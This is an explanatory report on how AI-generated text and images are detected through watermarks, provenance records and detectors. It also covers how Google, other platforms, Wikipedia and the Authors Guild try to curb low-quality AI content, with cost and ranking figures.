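Longer texts need a smaller share of green words to pass that threshold, with half required in a 50-word text but only 31% in an 800-word one. Mixing in human writing weakens the signal. If the 200 watermarked words appear in an 800-word article and a person wrote the rest, z falls to about 2.4, and the test no longer detects the watermark.

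Watermarking also depends on having a choice between suitable words. Android Authority cites Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where only "Mathematica" can follow. Watermarks are therefore weaker in factual passages and computer code.

### SynthID in practice

Google's SynthID-Text, which it has used in Gemini since 2024, works somewhat differently. The model draws several candidate words, and the key gives each one a score. The candidates compete in rounds, which higher-scoring words are more likely to win, and the final winner becomes the next word. To check a text, a detector recalculates the scores and averages them. A trial on about 20 million Gemini responses found no significant loss of quality in users' feedback, according to *Watermarking* (2026).

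Watermark detection works less well on short passages. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked passages with 200 word-pieces and 56% to 59% of those with 400. On code, it did little better than chance.

Companies may get better results with their own settings and detectors, which outsiders can't inspect. Google's method also includes a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) reports that the detector's accuracy dropped sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text.

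Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026 and has since extended this to many older ones. But *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says only certain organisations, such as fact-checkers, regulators and researchers, can currently use Anthropic's text detector. Each company also has its own watermark keys, and Nemecek and colleagues found no shared tool for checking every company's watermark. An ordinary reader therefore can't test a suspicious article for all of them.

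A detected watermark doesn't show that the model was the author. According to Anthropic, a person may have used Claude to proofread, translate or summarise their own work. When Claude only proofreads, only its corrections carry the watermark. Watermark detection doesn't misclassify a second-language writer's simple style as AI writing, but it may still flag the work of people who rely on AI for translation or heavy correction.

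Images are easier for the public to check. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that one program adds an invisible pattern to a finished picture and another reads it. In 2026, Google extended its SynthID checks from the Gemini app to Search and said it would add them to Chrome. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs are also adopting SynthID, which would let one check cover more generators.

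IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google has marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and that people have used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, or roughly once for every 2,000 marked items. Most people who see a marked picture evidently don't check it, so an automatic check would reach far more of them.

### How provenance records work

A provenance record states where a file came from and is attached to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are often called Content Credentials. A typical record works like this:

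1. A camera or program writes down how it made or edited the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's content changes, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key linked to a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. When someone opens the file, checking software recalculates the fingerprint and verifies the signature.

Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed entry and keep the earlier ones, so a news photograph could carry its editing history from the camera to the picture desk. Google's Pixel phones already attach these records, and Anthropic adds them to image files that Claude generates.

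A valid signature shows who signed the provenance record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the signer is honest or that the caption is true.

Provenance records are easily lost. Converting or re-saving a file can remove its metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original record. A missing record is therefore weak evidence about a file's origin. A surviving record can be very useful, particularly for showing that a disputed photograph came from a camera. Photographers can use it to answer false claims that AI made their pictures, more convincingly than they could with a detector.

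Plain web text rarely carries a usable provenance record, because a paragraph isn't usually a separate file. When someone copies it into a web page, they copy only the characters, without any record attached to the original document. Signing the whole page is also awkward, because publishers often change menus, advertisements and small details after publication, and each change to the signed content needs a new signature.

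A signature would also confirm who published an article, but many readers want to know whether AI wrote it. An editor could paste in a chatbot's article and truthfully sign it as the newspaper's publication. The record would not show that a chatbot wrote it unless somebody had recorded the use of AI at the time of writing.

### What happens in a reader's hands

Readers can paste text into public checking websites or use browser extensions from Pangram and GPTZero, but detectors vary greatly in quality. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), detectors' average accuracy scores on 49 texts by DeepSeek ranged from about 3% to 100%, and one tool averaged 55% on human texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors, with an overall score of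 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Readers who pick the first free tool in their search results may get a much worse one.

Readers can also ask a chatbot. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story it had published, and critics mocked the magazine for doing so. The best chatbots are now good at recognising AI text, but the choice of model matters. In the 860-document sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly attributed about 14% of fully human texts to AI, while Claude Fable 5.2 made no such errors. The chatbot in a free app may not be one of the models that did well.

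Cost limits automatic checking. *Frontier models need only one text* puts the standard price of checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, checking 20 pages of that length a day would cost about $7.50 with Pangram and 54 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. He and Govindan seem to have paid Pangram less, about 7.6 cents a page, or $1.50 for 20 pages. These prices are reasonable for an editor with one doubtful article but high for someone who wants a warning on every page they visit.

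A score can also be hard to interpret. "95% AI" might mean that a text is very likely to be AI-generated, or that AI wrote 95% of it. Even if it refers to likelihood, it may not be the chance that this particular page is AI-generated, which also depends on how common AI-generated pages are among those being checked. Creo and Ranganath argue that a percentage alone leaves a teacher unable to explain or defend an accusation. A yes-or-no answer can hide uncertainty. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Gemini's SynthID check gave such an answer with no measure of confidence.

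People may also trust a "human" verdict too much. In the earlier example, 100 of the 400 pages are AI-generated. A detector that catches 97% of AI pages and flags no human ones would pass 303 pages, only three of them AI-generated, so a page with a "human" verdict would have a 1% chance of being AI-generated. If all the AI text came from models that the detector can't recognise, it would pass all 400 pages, and a page with the same verdict would have a 25% chance of being AI-generated.

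Explanations might help people notice such failures. Creo and Ranganath built TELL, a free detector that highlights passages and gives reasons for its verdict. In one example, it points out that a text describes two servers but then calls one the client. A reader can check that contradiction, but human writers also contradict themselves. On a difficult set of texts, TELL caught 64% of the AI-generated texts when set to flag 1% of the human-written ones, which is much less accurate than the best commercial results.

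Creo and Ranganath compared TELL's explanations with comments from the expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study, and TELL's won 72% of the comparisons. But the judges were five AI models, and they assessed the quality of the explanations, not whether they helped anyone tell if a text was written by AI. Creo and Ranganath also warn that explanations can bias people towards a detector's answer even when it is wrong.

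An AI model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a text's mention of a date before modern chatbots existed as proof that the text was human. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas but AI-written prose, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. A reader could easily find the argument convincing, because old dates do suggest old texts.

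The pooled deepfake results by Diel and colleagues don't isolate the effect of detection software, so they can't show whether it improves people's judgement. An experiment on web text would need to have people judge pages first without a detector and then with one, and include pages the detector gets wrong. People who follow the detector even on those pages adopt its mistakes along with its accuracy. But if the detector is more accurate than they are, they may lose much of its benefit by overruling it whenever a text feels human.

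## Can search engines, platforms and publishers raise the quality of what readers see?

Search engines, platforms and publishers can make low-quality content less profitable and less visible, and several now have rules intended to do this. Google's main rule targets worthless pages made in bulk, whether by people or AI. Heavily AI-generated pages are fairly uncommon in its top results, but nobody outside Google seems to have shown how much its rules contribute to that, or whether the results have become more useful.

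### Why cheap articles pay

Suppose a website earns one cent of advertising income per visit. An article that costs $50 to research, write and edit needs 5,000 visits to break even, while one that an AI model writes for five cents needs five visits. For $50, a publisher could generate 1,000 of the AI-written articles. If each gets 20 visits, together they earn $200, a profit of $150.

Having an editor check the cheap articles would remove that profit. Half an hour of editing at $30 an hour raises an article's cost to $15.05, so it needs 1,505 visits to break even. A publisher who expects 20 visits per article can't afford that check.

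Cheap production can also serve the niche interests that Kommers and colleagues describe. A correct guide to an obscure board game that cost five cents to produce could help 20 people who would otherwise find nothing.

Moderate penalties do little to discourage content farms. If a search engine halved the visits to every article in the example, the 1,000 cheap articles would still make a total profit of $50. An article that cost $50 to produce and used to get 6,000 visits would go from a $10 profit to a $20 loss. The cheap articles would lose money only if the search engine removed more than three-quarters of their visits.

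How quickly a penalty arrives also matters. If each cheap article got its 20 visits every month, the whole set would earn back its cost in about eight days. A penalty after three months would leave the owner $550 ahead, enough to start again under another name.

### Signs of effort that are hard to fake

Fluent prose used to be evidence of effort because somebody had to spend time writing it or pay for it. It never guaranteed accuracy, but it made publishing thousands of unchecked pages expensive. Language models can now produce it for almost nothing, so readers and ranking systems need signs of quality that are much harder for a dishonest publisher to produce than for an honest one.

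Original reporting is one sign of quality. A model can invent an interview, but a real person named in it may deny having given one. An author's name is useful only if it belongs to someone with a reputation to lose, because names and portraits are easy to invent. A product test is more convincing if it includes measurements that another reviewer could repeat. Dated corrections suggest that somebody reads complaints, and readers can check them against archived copies of the page.

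Google may try to measure effort directly. Zyppy's *Content Effort* describes a numerical score called "contentEffort" and uses Google's published guidance to infer what the score might reward. It concludes that effort means evidence of useful work on the finished page, such as selection and editing, and not length, hours spent or human authorship in themselves. But an invented test result can also look like evidence of work, so a ranking system would do better with signs it can check against other sources.

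### Google's rules

Google was trying to demote poor websites long before chatbots existed, and its Panda update of 2011 aimed to do this (*The enshittification of online search*, 2025). In March 2024, it introduced its current policy against "scaled content abuse" (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The policy built on an older one about automatically generated content, and covers pages made by software, by people or by both.

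Google defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Its examples include using AI to make many pages "without adding value for users", stitching together text from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The definition doesn't cover a single bad AI article or a large AI-assisted site that helps its readers. In separate advice to site owners, Google describes AI as useful for researching a subject and adding structure to original content.

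Sites that break Google's policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds them with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. Gizmodo reported that Google has also extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers.

Two related Google policies cover content that exploits a site's existing reputation. One applies to people who buy an expired web address and fill it with worthless content, such as casino pages on a former elementary school's site. The other applies to content from outside companies that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well. In the European Economic Area, Google may rank this second kind of content separately from the rest of the site, but it doesn't apply the manual penalties it uses elsewhere.

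Google also employs people to rate the quality of pages. Under Google's (2025) guidelines, these raters must give the lowest rating if almost all of a page's main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with little or no effort, originality or added value. Using AI doesn't by itself determine the rating under the same guidelines.

One example in the guidelines is an article on praying mantises that starts calling them "praying mollies" and claims there are no poisonous snakes. The guidelines suggest that software probably wrote it without human editing, but give it the lowest rating "no matter how this content was created". Another example is about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site presents itself as a guide for parents, but its terms of use describe the articles as a demonstration for AI enthusiasts, possibly written in part by AI and not intended for the public.

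These instructions don't require raters to identify AI-written text, which most people do badly. A rater who strongly suspects scaled content abuse after looking at several pages of a site should give the lowest rating, even if it is unclear whether AI wrote the pages. However, Google (2023) says that the ratings help it evaluate its ranking systems and don't directly change how a page ranks.

### Have Google's results improved?

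In an April 2024 update to *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google said its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Outsiders can't check this figure without knowing which searches Google used and how it judged quality.

The share of AI content in the results rose over the same period, according to Originality.AI, which sells an AI detector. Its press release, *Google Wins Small AI Battles With Updates* (2024), gives a share of 2.3% before the release of the early language model GPT-2 and 10.2% in March 2024. This is more than a fourfold increase, though the release calls it a tripling. Hypertext (2024) reports 11.3% of the top 20 results two months later. The company's Hindi page, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*, gives 17.3% for September 2025.

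These figures are consistent with Google's claim. Google counted poor content written by people or AI, while Originality.AI counted all AI content, including useful pages. Both companies could be right if useful AI pages replaced worthless human ones.

The search-marketing company Ahrefs ran a larger study of Google's results, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026). It applied its own detector to about 150,000 pages that ranked in the top ten for 100,000 searches in June 2026. It also took a separate sample of about 100,000 pages, one per site, and checked whether Google had indexed them, since only indexed pages can appear in its results.

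| | Under 20% AI text | 80% AI text or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pages ranked first | 55.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of the pages ranked tenth | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Chance that Google had indexed a page of this kind | 49.3% | 40.4% |

Google's results therefore seem to contain less AI text than the web's recent output. Heavily AI-generated pages fill about a tenth of the top ten places, but make up about half of new articles, according to a Graphite estimate reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). This comparison exaggerates any filtering, because new articles compete with many years of older human writing. The indexing figures are a fairer test and show a smaller difference, with heavily AI-generated pages about 18% less likely to be in the index.

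Law concludes that Google penalises bad content, and that AI content ranks lower because it is usually worse. This agrees with Google's stated policy, but the study didn't measure quality. As Law acknowledges, sites that rely on AI may also be newer or less established, which would lower their ranking even if their articles were excellent.

Pages with less than half AI text also appeared in people's search results two to three times as often as pages with more. For publishers of AI text, this disadvantage is small compared with the savings on writing. At one cent of revenue per visit, an article that costs $50 to produce and gets 6,000 visits makes a profit of $10, while one that costs five cents and gets a third as many visits makes $19.95.

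Law found no sudden collapse in how often heavily AI-generated pages appeared, although marketers have published many examples of sites that grew quickly on AI content and then lost their visitors. Both can be true, because an average over thousands of pages can hide the collapse of a few sites. The study also covered only pages still online, so it would have missed sites that had shut down.

### What happened during the 2026 spam updates

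Google strengthens its enforcement several times a year through spam updates to its automated systems. It lists updates in March, June and August 2026 that each took less than three days. A fourth, in September, took nearly 14 days (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*).

The August update has the clearest before-and-after figures. Fernandez (2026), in *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*, reports that the company SE Ranking compared US search results for 100,000 terms. Between 17 and 22 August, 16.7% of the pages in the top ten fell out of the top 100, compared with 9.2% over five days in July with no announced update. More than half of the pages that dropped out in August might therefore have done so without the update.

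SE Ranking's figures show that the results changed more than in one ordinary week. It didn't examine the pages that fell or the ones that replaced them, so the figures don't show whether Google removed AI-generated pages or whether readers got better ones. Smaller measurements suggest that many sites were barely affected. The marketing agency iSocialWeb (2026) tracked 946 search terms and found that seven of its eight projects had a normal week in August. It also reports that, once the September update was over, it had changed the top ten results about as much as a normal fortnight would.

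Case studies give some idea of what Google targets. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* describes four sites that lost much of their visibility:

- One had filled pages for many countries from a template and added AI text. It disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 searches.
- One listed products using data from Amazon, with AI text at the bottom of its pages.
- One had 1.5 million indexed pages, about 85% of them in a section filled from templates. Its other sections included what looked like genuine contributions from users, but they lost visibility too.
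- One had more than 250,000 pages and redirected visitors to even riskier sites.

These cases fit a policy against mass-produced, worthless pages, since AI text was only one of several problems and wasn't mentioned for two of the sites. But the consultant who wrote them up was looking for sites that had fallen in search results, so the cases can't show how many similar sites didn't fall.

None of these measurements includes people's views on whether the results had become more useful. Independent research on that question is scarce, and *The enshittification of online search* notes that the last major study of search quality used data from 2011.

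### Taking away the advertising money

Unlike a lower ranking, advertising rules that cut off an article's advertising income could stop any article in the earlier example from breaking even, however cheap it was and however many visits it got.

In July 2025 YouTube clarified its rule against paying creators for mass-produced and repetitive videos, which it now calls "inauthentic content". The rule applies to videos that seem to follow one template with little variation, or that anyone could easily produce in bulk. Creators may use AI to make original videos, but they can't earn advertising income from near-identical slideshows, even if they make them by hand. Videos that break the rule can stay online, so it gives no protection against people who post to sell something or spread propaganda and don't need YouTube's money.

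Google's advertising policies similarly forbid its ads on pages with little valuable content of their own. Yet He and Govindan found AdSense, Google's advertising service for websites, on 16.9% of AI-dominant sites and 12.1% of other sites. AI-dominant sites don't necessarily break the policy, but Google could sensibly start by checking the single AdSense account behind the 18 sites with 290,000 posts.

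More selective or specialised advertising services, including Raptive and Mediavine, appeared on 3.7% of AI-dominant sites and 6.3% of other sites. Their entry standards may keep out some content farms, or AI-dominant sites may attract too few visitors to qualify.

Advertisers can also use lists such as NewsGuard's to keep their ads off particular sites. Many buy space through automated auctions and don't choose each site, which helps explain how well-known companies' ads funded a page with a false story about the Super Bowl. A list protects only the advertisers who use it, and its owner has to find new sites as fast as content farms open them.

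### Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025 English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete an AI-generated page immediately, without the usual week of discussion, if it shows clear signs that nobody checked it. These signs include a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, or references to works that don't exist. The rule is meant to reduce the burden on volunteers, who may need hours to check the references in an article that a chatbot wrote in seconds.

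This rule concerns where text came from, but it is triggered by signs of carelessness, which are much stronger evidence than writing style. Careful cheats can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking that the references exist, though that means doing some of the checking the rule is meant to encourage.

In March 2026 English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of AI models to write or rewrite article text, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. The ban applies mainly because of how text was produced, so it excludes accurate AI text as well as bad text. It saves volunteers from arguing over the quality of every AI draft, but they still have to recognise such drafts or rely on editors to admit using AI. No independent study seems to have tested whether either rule made articles more accurate.

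### Controls for users

Several services let people reduce the amount of AI content they see:

| Service | Introduced | What users can do | How the service identifies the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | July 2025 | Hide AI-generated pictures in image search | Public lists of sites that host them |
| Pinterest | October 2025 | See fewer AI-generated pictures in categories such as art and beauty | Data attached to files, and detectors |
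| TikTok | November 2025 | Choose to see more or less AI-generated video | Creators' labels, provenance records and detectors |
| Kagi | November 2025 | Report AI slop, which Kagi can then rank lower | Users' reports, which Kagi checks |

The first three controls target AI-generated content of any quality, while Kagi's targets only AI content that is also deceptive or of little value. All of them accommodate different tastes better than a ban does. Someone planning a real kitchen can avoid AI-generated designs that couldn't be built, and someone who enjoys AI art can keep seeing it.

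Controls that hide AI-generated content can hide only what the service recognises. Suppose that 100 of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the service recognises 40, mostly because their makers disclosed it. A control that hides all 40 leaves the other 60 in the feed, and makers who disclosed their use of AI lose viewers to those who didn't. Services can reduce this unfairness by relying more on detectors and less on disclosure, but they will then hide some human work by mistake. Independent measurements of how well these controls work seem to be lacking.

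### Certifying human work

Writers can also label their own work as human-written. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. An author registers the book, declares that a person wrote the text, and signs a licence to use the mark. The rules allow minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. Readers can look up certified books in a public database to check whether a book is using the mark without permission.

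The Guild relies on the author's word and doesn't test the manuscript. An author who lies breaks the licence and risks public embarrassment, which is a serious threat to an established novelist but not to someone publishing under an invented name. The mark is therefore most reliable for authors whom readers already had reason to trust.

Random checks could make it more reliable. If a detector's false alarm rate were 0.03%, the upper limit consistent with Pangram's recent result, it would wrongly flag about three in 10,000 human-written books. The writers of those three could show their drafts and notes. But books are much longer than the texts in that test, and checking many chapters separately would produce more false alarms.

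Certification covers only whether a person wrote the book, and an uncertified book may still be entirely human-written, since authors don't have to apply. The mark suits novels and memoirs, but the name of a qualified reviewer would be more useful on a page of medical advice.

### Can platforms enforce rules on quality?

Rules on quality are fairer to good AI-assisted work, but judging quality is slow. At one minute per page, reviewing the site with 1.5 million indexed pages would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. Search engines therefore have to judge most pages automatically and assess sites partly as a whole, which risks ranking good pages on bad sites too low. People also disagree about quality, as the three copy-editors did when judging which documents were slop.

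These problems are less serious if a rule targets only extreme cases. Rejecting an article about "praying mollies" doesn't require a detailed theory of quality. Signs across a whole site, such as copied text or an author credited with more articles than one person could write, can also justify closer inspection.

Platforms may be reluctant to remove slop because they earn money when people look at it. Google, for example, takes a share of AdSense income, including income from content farms. Search Engine Land (2025) objects that Google asks raters to give low-effort AI pages the lowest score while promoting its own AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

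If Google argued that its rule concerns added value and that a summary can save readers time, that defence would depend on the summary's sources. For searches about health, finance, law and politics, Originality.AI's *AI Studies* classified about one in ten of the sources cited in AI Overviews as AI-generated. More than half of the citations came from outside the top 100 search results, where the AI-generated share was 12.8%, compared with 7.7% within the top 100. Lowering a poor page's rank does less good if an AI Overview can still cite it.

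AI summaries also reduce visits to the publishers that Google's rules are supposed to reward. If each visit earns one cent and half of an article's readers read only the summary, an article that costs $50 to produce gets 3,000 visits instead of 6,000 and loses $20 instead of making $10. The five-cent article still breaks even at five visits.
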